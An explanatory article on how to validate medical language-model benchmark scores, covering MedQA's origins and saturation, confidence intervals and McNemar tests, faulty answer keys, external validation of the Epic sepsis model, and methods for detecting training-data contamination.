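# Validating language-model benchmark results on independent question sets and held-out medical datasets

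## What it means to validate a benchmark score

A language-model benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, with a scoring rule, that researchers use to compare models. The best-known medical benchmarks consist of multiple-choice questions in the style of licensing exams, and a high score is often taken as evidence that a model knows medicine. Validating the score means checking how well it supports that conclusion, mostly by testing the model on questions or cases from other sources.

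A typical question, shortened, describes a 27-year-old man who has had pain on urinating for three days and had unprotected sex on a recent trip to Cancun. His urine contains white blood cells, but a urine culture is negative. The options for the most likely cause are *Chlamydia trachomatis*, systemic lupus erythematosus, *Mycobacterium tuberculosis* and *Treponema pallidum*. The recorded answer is *Chlamydia*, a sexually transmitted bacterium that a routine urine culture does not detect.

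To score a model on this question, a program sends it the case and the four lettered options and asks for one letter. The program compares the reply with the answer key, the list of recorded correct answers, and records 1 for a match and 0 for anything else. The model's accuracy is the average of these scores over the whole set. Stanford AIMS's *MedHELM MedQA*, a public table of results, contains such scores for 13 models on 1,000 questions. Griot, Vanderdonckt and colleagues (2025), in *Pattern Recognition or Medical Knowledge?*, instead scored models by log-likelihood, taking the option to which the model assigned the highest probability as its answer. The two methods can produce different answers to the same question, and the key can be wrong or out of date.

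Each question or case in a benchmark is an item. A question bank is a larger collection of exam-style items that one publisher, examining body or company keeps, usually to sell to students or to build exams from.

### MedQA

The question about the man back from Cancun comes from MedQA, which Jin, Pan and colleagues introduced in *What Disease does this Patient Have?* (2020) as a hard test for the question-answering systems of the time. It has 12,723 questions in English, 34,251 in simplified Chinese and 14,123 in traditional Chinese. Medical papers that mention MedQA usually mean the English part, which follows the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE). Of 100 sampled questions from this part, 98 described a patient and then asked for a diagnosis, treatment, test or mechanism. Jin and colleagues randomly deleted one wrong option from each question to leave four, so blind guessing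 scores 25%. They also split the questions at random, with 80% for training, 10% for development and 10% for testing, which left 1,273 in the test set.

Their best system got 36.7% of that test set right. The top model on Vals AI's *MedQA* leaderboard now has 96.52%. The leaderboard no longer takes new models because the benchmark is saturated, meaning that the best models score too close to the maximum to be told apart. MedQA has still been influential. In *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025) reviewed the 100 most cited papers on medical language models from the preceding five years. They found that 60% tested models on public benchmarks built from medical exams, most commonly MedQA.

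The origin of MedQA's English questions is less clear than most papers suggest. Griot and colleagues attribute them to the National Board of Medical Examiners, the body responsible for the USMLE. In their appendix, Jin and colleagues report scraping them from three exam-preparation websites, Medbullets, AMBOSS and Lecturio. Their main text describes the questions as a mixture of real exam questions and mock tests, all freely accessible online. The difference matters for validation because someone who checks a MedQA result on new AMBOSS questions is using one of MedQA's own sources.

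### Private and held-out

Anyone can download a public question set such as MedQA. The owner of a gated set releases it under conditions, and only the owner can see a private set. These terms describe who has access today, not whether a particular model has already been exposed to the items. A set is held out from a model if its items were not used to train the model, tune it, or choose it over other versions.

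A private question set is not necessarily held-out, though people often treat the two as the same. A publisher's questions can leak, or a scraper can copy the free ones into a public dataset, as happened with MedQA. A company can also make its own private set less reliable by reusing it, even without a leak. If its engineers try twenty versions of a model on the same 500 unpublished questions and keep the best, the winning score is partly luck on those questions.

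Questions can be public and still be held out. If an examining body publishes a paper in June, its questions are held out for a model whose knowledge cutoff (the date after which its training data contains little or nothing) is in March, provided that the model cannot search the web during the test. The problem is contamination, the presence of test items or close copies of them in the training data, and keeping the questions secret is one way to prevent it. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a scheme that does this. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced it in July 2026, and it tests models on datasets that their developers cannot access.

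### Four claims behind one number

Suppose a model scores 92% on a set of exam questions. People use a score like this to support at least four claims, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

| Claim | Data that would test it |
|---|---|
| The model did this well on these items | The same items, run again and scored against a checked key |
| It would do as well on new items of the same kind | Held-out items from the same source |
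| It would do as well on another source's items | Held-out items from a different publisher, examining body or country |
| It would do as well in clinical work | Patient records, clinicians' own questions, or trials with real patients |

Running the same items again tests only the first claim. Useful replication here means testing the same claim on new items, from the original source or another.

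Educational testing has long had a similar ladder. The psychometrician Michael Kane broke the argument from a test answer to a decision into a chain of inferences, which *Validation of educational assessments* sets out for medical educators. An examiner goes from the answer to a score, from separate scores to performance on the test as a whole, from there to performance in real life, and finally to a decision about the candidate. Any of these steps can be unjustified. *Using Kane's validity framework to examine the implications of feedback* describes the generalisation step as the degree to which the chosen items represent the "universe" of possible ones. This is hard to establish for exam questions. A doctor who has learned medicine will probably treat two publishers' questions much alike, but a model may have read many questions in one publisher's style and few in the other's, so the table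 gives a different source its own row.

The first two claims look almost identical, and a single accuracy figure doesn't show which one its author is making. NIST's *New Report*, which in February 2026 introduced the agency's publication on statistical models for AI evaluation, distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", which is performance on the fixed set of questions, from "generalized accuracy", which is performance across the wider population of similar questions. NIST worked with results from 22 models on three general benchmarks. On one of them, a science test called GPQA-Diamond, some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. This means that one model did better on the test questions, but there isn't good evidence that it would do better on other similar questions.

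The furthest step is from a benchmark score to performance in clinical work, and readers of a headline score tend to take it without noticing. Psychologists would ask about the benchmark's construct validity, the degree to which it measures what it is supposed to measure. When construct validity is low, a high score may be irrelevant or even misleading, according to *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles on language-model benchmarks.

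Alaa and colleagues tried to measure the gap between models' performance on MedQA and on real clinical cases. They used questions whose correct answer was a drug or a diagnosis. For each question, they searched the records of a large academic medical centre for ten progress notes in which a physician had written that drug or diagnosis under "Assessment and Plan". They then tested seven models on both the questions and the matched cases. GPT-4 fell from 71% on MedQA to 28% on the cases. Llama 3 fell only from 54% to 48%, moving from sixth place on MedQA to first on the cases. GPT-4 was right on 29% of the cases matched to questions it had answered correctly, compared with 28% of all cases, so a correct MedQA answer was almost no help in predicting whether it would be right on the matched cases.

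These models are old, and the figures are little guide to how current ones perform. The comparison is also rough, because the notes came without answer options, GPT-4 often gave no answer, and two cases that share a diagnosis may have little else in common. But the design fits the claim, because it tests for the same knowledge as the exam question in a setting where a clinician would need it.

### The standard error, and what it leaves out

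Even the modest claim about new items of the same kind comes with uncertainty, because a different draw of questions would have given a different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the usual formula. An item that the model gets right with probability p has a score of 0 or 1, and the variance of that score is p(1 − p). Averaging n independent items divides the variance by n, and the square root of the result is the standard error:

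SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

For a score of 92% on 500 items, the standard error is √(0.92 × 0.08 / 500), or about 0.012. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% confidence interval of 2.4 percentage points either way, from 89.6% to 94.4%. The same score on MedQA's 1,273 test items would be uncertain by about 1.5 points. Halving the interval takes four times as many items. *evalci* (2026), a paper on software for comparing models, criticizes the literature for largely treating scores as exact measurements and reporting them without error bars.

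The formula assumes that the items are drawn independently from a larger population, but questions often come in groups, for example when several follow one patient description. Miller recalculated the standard errors of some non-medical benchmarks to allow for this. On DROP, which asks many questions about each passage, the recalculated standard error was about three times the simple one. In an extreme medical case, 500 items might consist of 100 patient descriptions with five questions each, and a model might always get all five right or all five wrong. The test would then provide only 100 independent observations, and the uncertainty on a score of 92% would grow from 2.4 points to 5.3.

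Part of the uncertainty in a score comes from the model, which may answer the same question differently on a second run. The simple formula already includes this when each question is asked once. Asking each question several times and averaging the results reduces the total variance. In Miller's worked example, where the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions, a second answer per question cuts that variance by a third, and no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds. The rest comes from the choice of questions, which does not matter for a claim about those questions alone. This is why NIST finds the simple formula's interval too wide for benchmark accuracy.

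This arithmetic does not account for errors that push every score in the same direction. Suppose the model had seen 200 of the 500 items in training and got all 200 right. It would then have answered only 260 of the 300 new items correctly, or 86.7%, which is well below the interval of 89.6% to 94.4%. A faulty answer key would also bias the score, as would a source whose house style makes its questions easy. Adding more questions from the same source would narrow the interval without correcting the bias.

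### External validation in medicine

Medical statisticians faced this problem long before language models, with clinical prediction models, which are formulas or algorithms that estimate a patient's risk of having or developing a disease. *The validation of prediction models deserves more recognition* (Mansmann and Ön, 2025) quotes a definition under which such a model is valid if it works satisfactorily for patients other than those whose data produced it. Internal validation tests the model on the population used to build it, while external validation uses patients from another place or time.

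Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, divide external validation by the kind of new data used. Data from a similar population test whether performance is reproducible, data from a different population test whether it is transportable, and data from many relevant settings test whether it generalises. These closely parallel testing a language model on new items from the same source, items from another source, and items from several sources. They also consider it a misnomer to call the two halves of a randomly split dataset independent, because both come from the same place. MedQA's test set is a random tenth of one scraped pool, so a good score on it is an internal validation for a model that learned from the other nine tenths.

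The Epic Sepsis Model is the example people usually cite. Epic, a large American vendor of hospital record systems, built it to warn staff of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and hundreds of hospitals installed it. The standard measure for such a model is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with the condition a higher risk score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing scores 0.5. Fierce Healthcare reported in 2021 that Epic's own documents gave an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. When researchers at the University of Michigan tested the model that year on about 38,500 stays at their own hospital, they got 0.63. At the alert threshold the hospital used, the model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, and only 12% of its alerts were correct.

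Epic replied that the hospital had chosen a low threshold and had not tuned the tool first. The threshold affects the number of false alarms, but it cannot explain the drop in AUC to 0.63, because AUC is calculated over all thresholds. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, gave a better explanation in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and had dated its onset to the moment a clinician acted, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The model had therefore learned to predict sepsis that clinicians had already recognised. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and discarded scores from after staff had intervened. Singh added that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that it measured something less useful to hospitals. The answer key of an exam benchmark can likewise make its score measure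 something less useful.

Michigan's figure is one of several published external validations of the first Epic model, which range from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) followed 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems and ran the old model alongside its successor. The successor, which each site had first tuned on its own past patients, scored between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported. The old model scored between 0.65 and 0.84. All four sites used the same definition of sepsis, so the definition cannot explain that spread. Testing the old model at only one site could have confirmed or refuted Epic's original figures, depending on the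 site.

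## Checking whether a benchmark can still tell models apart

Before collecting new questions, it makes sense to check whether the existing benchmark can still tell models apart. If the ten best models all score about 96%, one model's 96% is not evidence that it is better than the other nine, and a replication cannot confirm a difference that the original result did not show.

The four steps of the check are converting the gap between two scores into a number of questions, comparing that number with its standard error, estimating how many questions have faulty answers, and counting the questions on which strong models still disagree. The check can begin with published scores, but counting disagreements requires each model's result on each question. Stanford AIMS has released these results for the 13 models in its table for MedHELM, which it now marks as saturated.

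Scores bunch together at the top for three reasons, which often act at once. The models may know nearly all of the material. Errors in the answer key may hold every score below 100%, so a better model has no more points to gain. Or too few questions may remain that some strong models get right and others get wrong, so the ranking depends on a handful of items. Harder questions help when the models know the material, but they don't correct a bad answer key. Newer questions may not help either. Spain's 2026 medical exams were saturated when they were new.

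MedQA scores rose from 36.7% in 2020 to near the maximum in about five years. In 2022, the best fine-tuned system reached 50.3% and OpenAI's Codex reached 60.2%, according to earlier results cited in *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026). GPT-4 scored 86.1% in 2023, and 90.2% with a set of elaborate prompts. OpenAI's o1 had reached 96.0% by January 2025, according to *MedXpertQA* (2025), which introduced a harder benchmark. The top score has barely changed since then. In April 2026, o1 was still first on the Vals AI leaderboard, ahead of GPT 5, GPT 5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview.

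### From percentages to questions

The top three models on that leaderboard were o1 at 96.52%, GPT 5.1 at 96.38% and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at 96.37%. Vals AI drew its 2,000 questions at random from MedQA. The official test set has only 1,273 questions, so at least 727 came from the training and development sets. One percentage point is 20 questions, so third place is three questions behind first, and eleventh place is 14 behind.

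These counts are approximate because a score of 96.52% does not correspond to a whole number of questions out of 2,000. Vals AI also ran each question in versions with racial stereotypes added, and the published figure may be an average over the versions.

A score of 96.52% on 2,000 questions has a standard error of about 0.41 points, or eight questions, by the formula in the previous section. The 95% confidence interval runs from 95.7% to 97.3%, and the next ten models all score within it.

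Looking at one model's interval is a blunt way to compare two models that answered the same questions. McNemar's test is sharper because it uses only the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. Suppose that model A alone was right on b questions and model B alone was right on c. The gap between them is b − c questions. If neither model is really better, the standard error of that gap is

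SE = √(b + c)

and the gap should be about twice as large as this before it counts as evidence of a difference. A gap of three questions can never pass. Even if the two models differed on only three questions and the same model won all three, that would happen by chance one time in four. The smallest gap that can pass at the usual 5% level is six questions, and only if the losing model wins none.

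MedQA can still help compare weaker models. Vals AI says it archived the benchmark because almost all recently released models score over 95%, but only 13 of the 95 entries in its table do. Claude Sonnet 4.6, at 92.06%, is about 89 questions behind o1, a far larger gap than chance would produce. MedQA scores could still help someone choose between two small models that can run on a hospital's own computers.

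Some of the low scores have little to do with medical knowledge. Command R+ scored 2.65%, below the 25% expected from blind guessing, and Vals AI notes that this model struggled to give its answers in the required format. Llama 4 Maverick scored 43.30% on this leaderboard but 89.87% in Nananukul and Kejriwal's test, which used the official MedQA test set. A 47-point difference cannot come from the choice of questions. When two testers get such different results for the same model, the prompts and the code that reads the answers need checking before anyone interprets a gap between models.

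### How a faulty key limits the score

A question can have a wrong or outdated answer key, or it can lose a figure or table it depends on when someone copies it from a website. The best-known check of MedQA for these faults is in *Capabilities of Gemini Models in Medicine* (2024), by the Google team behind the Med-Gemini family of medical models. The team asked at least three US physicians to answer each question in the test set, judge the recorded answer and say whether any information was missing. The team then used these votes to simulate many panels of three physicians.

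The share of MedQA questions counted as faulty depends heavily on how many of the three panel members must agree. When all three had to agree, an average of 7.4% of the questions, or about 94, counted as faulty: 3.8% lacked necessary information, 2.9% probably had a wrong answer key, and 0.7% had more than one correct answer. When two votes were enough, the team discarded up to 20.9%.

A little algebra shows what the wrong keys do to a score. Let e be the share of questions with a wrong key, a the model's accuracy on the remaining questions, and m the share of wrong keys that the model happens to match. Then

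score = (1 − e)a + em

With e at 2.9%, a model that always gave the medically correct answer would match none of the wrong keys and score 97.1%, which is 0.6 points above the leaders' 96.5%. The leaders' accuracy on the correctly keyed questions is 99.4% if they also match none of the wrong keys, and 97.0% if they match 80% of them. Their score is therefore compatible with an error rate of either 0.6% or 3% on those questions.

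Some evidence suggests that models match the answer key on faulty questions fairly often. Med-Gemini's accuracy rose only from 91.1% to 91.8% when the team removed the questions with missing information or a wrong key, which implies that the model had agreed with the key on about four fifths of the removed questions. Many of these only lacked a figure or a lab result, so the answer may still have been easy to guess. But the physicians' 2.9% amounts to about 37 wrong keys, and Nananukul and Kejriwal found just 12 MedQA questions that all twelve models in their main analysis missed. If the physicians were right, then on at least 25 of the 37 questions, one or more of the models chose the recorded wrong answer. Some of those matches would be luck, but the models may have memorized others.

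### What a score of 100% can mean

To get a perfect score on an uncorrected answer key, a model would have to reproduce every error in it. Companies that report 100% on licensing questions have dealt with this by changing the key. OpenEvidence (2025), which makes a medical search engine for doctors, announced such a score in August 2025. Four months later, a company called System announced its own. *System Synthesize Scores 100% on United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE)* (Gangireddy and Dulout, 2025) explains that result, which was based on 325 text-only questions from the official sample exams.

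On one question, System adopted a correction that OpenEvidence had already made and that seven psychiatrists had endorsed. On another, about a patient with HIV, the official answer is cardiovascular disease, but System's software chose non-HIV-related malignancy based on an October 2024 guideline. The sample exam dates from June 2022, and the software gave the official answer when the company restricted it to sources from before 2022. The score against the published key was therefore 323 out of 325, or 99.4%.

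Both changes may be medically sound, but the company describes rechecking only the keys that disagreed with its software's answers. Such a review can raise a score but never lower it, because nobody checks whether any of the 323 matching keys were also wrong. A fair correction would cover all the questions, or a random sample of them, and use reviewers who don't know the model's answers.

Even an undisputed 325 out of 325 would not show that a system makes no mistakes. The usual formula wrongly gives a standard error of zero at 100%. A system that gets one question in 110 wrong still has about a 5% chance of a perfect run on 325 questions, so an error rate of up to about 0.9% remains plausible. OpenEvidence's founder, Daniel Nadler, agreed in Fierce Healthcare's *OpenEvidence AI scores 100% on USMLE as company launches free explanation model* that a licensing-exam score is not the best way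 to evaluate the product in a clinical context.

### Fourteen models on four benchmarks

In September 2026 Nananukul and Kejriwal ran 14 models on four multiple-choice benchmarks. MedMCQA comes from Indian medical entrance exams. PubMedQA gives the abstract of a published study and asks for a yes, no or maybe answer to the study's research question. MedBullets contains clinical cases for the later steps of the US licensing exam, taken from one of the websites that supplied MedQA's questions. The human-expert scores come from earlier work, and MedBullets has none.

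| Accuracy (%) | MedQA (1,273 questions) | MedMCQA (1,000) | PubMedQA (500) | MedBullets (303) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 94.7 | 83.8 | 81.6 | 87.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 94.7 | 83.8 | 78.0 | 89.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 94.4 | 82.4 | 76.0 | 87.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 94.0 | 81.8 | 77.8 | 88.4 |
| MedGemma 27B | 92.0 | 79.7 | 77.4 | 82.5 |
| Qwen 3.5 35B | 91.9 | 77.3 | 80.6 | 81.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 89.9 | 79.4 | 80.8 | 79.2 |
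| Mistral Large 3 | 88.8 | 80.8 | 77.4 | 82.2 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 90.6 | 75.5 | 78.4 | 84.2 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 91.9 | 74.1 | 80.8 | 77.2 |
| MedGemma 4B | 85.5 | 73.0 | 74.8 | 69.3 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 85.3 | 68.8 | 75.0 | 72.3 |
| Ministral 8B | 77.4 | 69.3 | 77.0 | 63.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.5 | 58.4 | 77.8 | 57.4 |
| Human experts | 87.0 | 90.0 | 78.0 | – |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 86.1 | 73.7 | 81.2 | – |

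On MedQA, the four leading models got 1,205, 1,205, 1,202 and 1,196 questions right. The nine-question gap between first and fourth would be significant under McNemar's test only if one of those two models was right and the other wrong on at most 21 questions. On MedBullets, the same four are within five questions of one another. Their confidence intervals overlap on all four benchmarks, so Nananukul and Kejriwal treat them as one unranked tier. The fourteen models in the table include no Claude models and none of Google's general-purpose Gemini models, so the table does not show how the strongest models of late 2026 compare.

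The results on individual questions explain why the leaders are so close. All twelve models in the main analysis, which leaves out GPT-OSS 120B and Qwen 3.5 35B, answered the same 47% of the questions correctly and missed the same 3.5%, so those questions cannot affect the ranking. The four leaders disagreed on 445 of the 3,076 questions, about one in seven, and only these can affect how the four rank against each other.

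Faulty answer keys could make even those 445 questions unreliable, so Nananukul and Kejriwal had a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, audit the keys. The model was given each question, the options and the key, but not the other models' answers. A second reviewer then tried to defend each flagged key, and the flag was kept only if this reviewer also rejected the key. Flags were kept for 65 of the 107 questions that every model had missed, 60 of the 445 disputed questions, and none of the 60 questions sampled from those that every model had solved. Removing the 125 flagged questions raised each model's accuracy by two to three points and changed the ranking only by breaking a tie between the two DeepSeek models.

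In this test, faulty keys lowered the scores without favouring any model. However, no clinician has confirmed or rejected the audit's flags, and the language model used for the audit may make the same mistakes as the models it is checking. The audit also skipped about a third of the questions, those on which the four leading models agreed but the weaker models split. It would therefore have missed a wrong key if the leaders all agreed on a different answer and a weaker model happened to match the key.

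### Is only the licensing exam saturated?

Nananukul and Kejriwal conclude that only MedQA, the licensing-exam benchmark, is saturated. They point out that the best MedQA score rose by 34.5 points between 2022 and 2026 and is now well above the expert score. The best models are still 6.2 points below the experts on MedMCQA, and PubMedQA scores have barely changed since 2023.

The conclusion holds up fairly well for MedMCQA. The best score is ten points higher than in 2023, larger models do consistently better than smaller ones, and the experts' score of 90% suggests that models can still gain points. Some of those points will stay out of reach, since all the models missed the same 48 of the 1,000 questions and several of those have garbled answer options.

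PubMedQA, by contrast, barely separates the models. GPT-4 scored 81.2% in 2023, and the best of the fourteen models scored 81.6%, an improvement of two questions out of 500. Llama 3.1 8B, which came last on every other benchmark, outscored DeepSeek V4 Pro, a model about 200 times its size. The confidence intervals of all fourteen models include 78.2%. The scores in the table give a correlation of 0.94 between MedQA and MedBullets but only 0.30 between MedQA and PubMedQA, which is hard to distinguish from zero with fourteen models.

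PubMedQA is the most saturated of the four benchmarks in the sense that usually matters, which is that it no longer separates models. The best models have still not mastered the material. Scores cluster around 80%, probably because of the answer key. All twelve models missed the same 8.4% of questions, the highest share on any of the benchmarks, and many of these depend on whether a qualified finding counts as "yes" or "maybe". One is whether the Barthel index, a scale of daily functioning, is adequate on its own for measuring outcome after a stroke. The key has "yes", but all twelve models answered "no". Human experts scored only 78%, which suggests that they have the same trouble with the key.

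PubMedQA also shows why it is not enough to count the questions on which models disagree. Those questions help rank models only if stronger models tend to get them right. On 172 of PubMedQA's 500 questions, some of the twelve models were right and others were wrong, but the models that are stronger elsewhere do not reliably do better on those questions, so most of the disagreement adds noise to the ranking.

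### The benchmarks that came after MedQA

*MedXpertQA* widened the gaps between models' scores again by using harder exam-style questions. OpenAI's o1 fell from 96.0% on MedQA to 44.67% on the new text questions, DeepSeek-R1 from 92.38% to 37.76%, and GPT-4o from 84.40% to 30.37%. The gap between o1 and DeepSeek-R1 nearly doubled, from 3.6 points to 6.9. Writing harder questions also creates mistakes. Experts reviewed the altered questions and options before release and corrected 399 cases in which the options did not apply.

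Errors in the answer key can also lower scores, so low scores do not prove that a benchmark has room left for models to improve. Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Medmarks*, tested 61 models, which averaged about 24% on MedXpertQA and 44% on MedCalc-Bench, a test of medical calculations such as risk scores. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) describes an audit of MedCalc-Bench in which five copies of an AI auditor checked each of its 1,047 test answers. At least four of the five marked 279 answers (26.6%) as suspicious, and reviewers agreed with the auditor in all seven cases they checked by hand. With so few cases checked, about a third of the flags could be false without making that agreement very surprising, but nearly a fifth of the answers would still be wrong.

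OpenAI's HealthBench uses 5,000 realistic conversations about health instead of multiple-choice questions, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *HealthBench* page. Physicians wrote the criteria for grading the replies. A subset called HealthBench Hard contains only difficult conversations.

In April 2026 OpenAI added HealthBench Professional, which covers clinicians' tasks in consultation, documentation and medical research. GPT-5.4 running inside ChatGPT for Clinicians had the highest score at release, 59.0, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. That score is for the model and the product together. Without the product, GPT-5.4 scored 48.1, compared with 47.0 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 43.8 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Physicians who wrote their own answers, with unlimited time and web access, scored 43.7. The product added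 10.9 points to GPT-5.4's score, more than twice the 4.3-point gap between the highest and lowest of the three models.

OpenAI designed the benchmark to stay useful as models improve. It chose the tasks from 15,079 candidates and over-sampled, by a factor of about 3.5, those that were difficult for its own recent models, according to the abstract on Wizwand, a site that collects benchmark results. In about a third of the tasks, physicians deliberately tried to make the models fail. These choices keep scores low at first, but they also mean that the score of 59.0 does not measure performance on a typical clinical request. They probably also put OpenAI's models at some disadvantage, since competitors' models may have different weaknesses. However, OpenAI built the test and ran its own models on it, which could favor them.

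Scores had risen by September. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement gives that model 63.4, Claude Fable 5 60.9, GPT-5.6 Sol 60.5, Claude Fable 5.1 58.1, Claude Opus 5 56.4 and Gemini 3.8 Flash 52.1. It includes no scores for MedQA or MedXpertQA. OpenAI adjusted these figures for answer length, so they are comparable with April's only if those were adjusted the same way. It also ran its models at several reasoning-effort levels and reported the highest score, which favours a model with more attempts. The table has no error bars.

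Whether stronger models keep outscoring weaker ones is a better guide to how long HealthBench Professional will remain useful than the distance from 63 to 100. Specialists with unlimited time score 43.7, so nobody knows what the best possible answers would get, and scores could level off well below 100, as they did on PubMedQA. In June 2026, OpenAI reported in *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* that GPT-5.5 Instant, which free users can access, had roughly caught up with its frontier models on a group of health tests that included this one. That could have been the start of a plateau, but GPT-6 Astra's lead of 2.9 points over GPT-5.6 Sol in September suggests that stronger models could still score somewhat higher.

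## Checking for memorised questions and test-taking shortcuts

A model can pick the right option without the medical knowledge a question is supposed to test. It may have seen the question in training, or the options may give the answer away. Researchers can check for both problems using existing questions before collecting new ones.

Contamination raises a model's score only if the model has memorised something that helps it answer the questions. Suppose a model would score 85% on unseen questions, and 30% of a benchmark's questions were in its training data. It would score 89.5% if it had memorised the answers to all of those questions, and still 85% if it had memorised none. Most contamination tests detect signs that a model was trained on the questions, and few measure how many points this added to its score.

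The tests also require different kinds of access to the model. In the table below, tokens are the words and word fragments the model reads and writes.

| Test | What the tester needs |
|---|---|
| Searching for copied text | The training data |
| Likelihood score, such as Min-K%++ | The probability of every possible next token |
| Exchangeability test | The probability that the model gives to a long text |
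| Completing a truncated question | The model's written answers |
| Rebuilding a question from its options | The model's written answers |

People who test closed commercial models usually get only written answers, so they are limited to the last two.

### Searching for copied text

The most direct test is to look for the questions in the training data. A program converts the text to lowercase, removes punctuation, and searches the training data for every run of, say, 13 consecutive words in each question. A question with a match counts as contaminated.

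For most commercial models only the developer can run this search, so everyone else has to trust the developer's report. Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, note that such filters can fail because of bugs, and that some companies have released models without any contamination study.

A match does not prove that the model saw the question. The passages in SQuAD, a reading test built on Wikipedia, will match the training data of any model trained on Wikipedia, even if that data never included the questions. Stock phrases in patient descriptions, such as a list of normal vital signs, could cause similar false alarms in medicine. The search also misses reworded or translated questions.

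### Completing a truncated question

A tester who lacks the training data can still check whether the model can recite a benchmark. The tester gives it the first half of a question, asks it to finish the text exactly as it appears in the named dataset, and compares the result with the real second half. Exam questions often have predictable endings, so the tester repeats the request without naming the dataset. If the completions are more accurate when the dataset is named, the model has probably memorised some of its text.

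Nananukul and Kejriwal ran this test on 180 questions from MedQA, MedMCQA and MedBullets, using the twelve models in their main analysis. They scored the completions with ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. The average score was 22.4 out of 100 when the prompt included the dataset's name and 22.3 when it didn't. Only 10 of the 2,160 completions with the name were nearly word for word, compared with 4 of 2,160 without it.

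This is good evidence that the models cannot reproduce these benchmarks on request, but weaker evidence that they were not trained on them. A model may have memorised the answer to a case without being able to reproduce the case itself, and some developers may have trained their models not to reproduce long passages.

### Likelihood scores

Training a model on a text raises the probability it assigns to that text. Likelihood tests use this to estimate whether a text was in the training data.

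Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Min-K%++*, compare the probability of each token with the probabilities of the alternatives. The score for one token x, given the text before it, is

z = (log p(x) − μ)/σ

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the log probability over all possible next tokens, with each token weighted by its probability. The score for the whole text is the average of the lowest z values, for example the lowest 20%. A high score suggests that the model trained on the text.

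Suppose the next token in a question has a probability of 0.2. If nine other tokens share the remaining 0.8 equally, the real token is the model's top choice and z is 2. If one other token has all of the remaining 0.8, z is −2. A test based only on the real token's probability would give both cases the same score.

The main weakness of likelihood tests is that models also give high probabilities to predictable text they have not seen. In *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective*, Ke, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how well different methods separated training texts from unseen ones in five older open models. They used the AUC, the measure from the sepsis studies, on which guessing scores 0.5. Min-K%++ averaged 0.677 on Wikipedia text and 0.587 on posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. Their own method, which allows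 for the text's predictability in a different way, averaged 0.696 and 0.628 on the same sources.

Even these modest results may overstate how well the detectors work. The unseen texts were newer than the training texts, so a detector could do well partly by recognising new topics.

Min-K%++ is too inaccurate to pick out individual contaminated questions. When Ke and colleagues set its threshold to wrongly flag 5% of unseen Wikipedia texts, it caught only 15.7% of the texts the models had trained on. If a model had trained on 127 of MedQA's 1,273 test questions and the method worked equally well on MedQA, Min-K%++ would correctly flag about 20 of the 127 and wrongly flag about 57 of the other 1,146, so roughly three in four flags would be false.

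### Shuffling the questions

Oren and colleagues' exchangeability test checks a whole benchmark at once. A public benchmark is usually a file with its questions in a fixed order. If that order is arbitrary, a model that has never seen the file should not give the published order a higher probability than a shuffled one, but a model that has memorised part of the file probably will.

The tester joins all the questions into one long text and records the probability that the model gives to it. The tester then shuffles the questions and repeats the measurement many times. If s of the m shuffled versions are at least as probable as the published one, the p-value is

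p = (1 + s)/(m + 1)

If the model assigns each of 99 shuffles a lower probability than the published order, p is 0.01. Each shuffle requires a new run of the model because the probability of a question depends on the questions before it. Oren and colleagues also give a more sensitive version of the test, which divides the file into blocks and compares the published order with the average shuffle within each block.

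To evaluate the contamination test, researchers trained a small model on ordinary text mixed with ten known test sets. The method detected all seven sets that appeared at least ten times in the training data, but none of the three that appeared once. In further runs, detection became reliable at around four copies. The researchers then applied the method to four public models, including LLaMA2-7B and Mistral-7B, and found little evidence of widespread contamination.

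Unlike the other methods, the exchangeability test has a known rate of false alarms, but only if the order of the questions carries no information. If a file groups questions by textbook chapter, each question helps to predict the next, and even a model that has never seen the file may assign a higher probability to the published order. Benchmark creators can prevent this by shuffling the questions before publishing them.

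A clean result does not rule out contamination, because the model may have seen the questions only once, in different words, or in another order. A positive result shows that the file was probably in the training data, but does not measure how many points the model gained from it.

### An audit of medical image questions

In a June 2026 audit, *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision–Language Benchmarks*, Xu, Wu and Ryu tried several of these methods on medical benchmarks and found that some produce convincing false alarms. They tested four open models on three public sets of questions about medical images: the English part of SLAKE (1,061 questions), PathVQA (6,719) and VQA-RAD (451).

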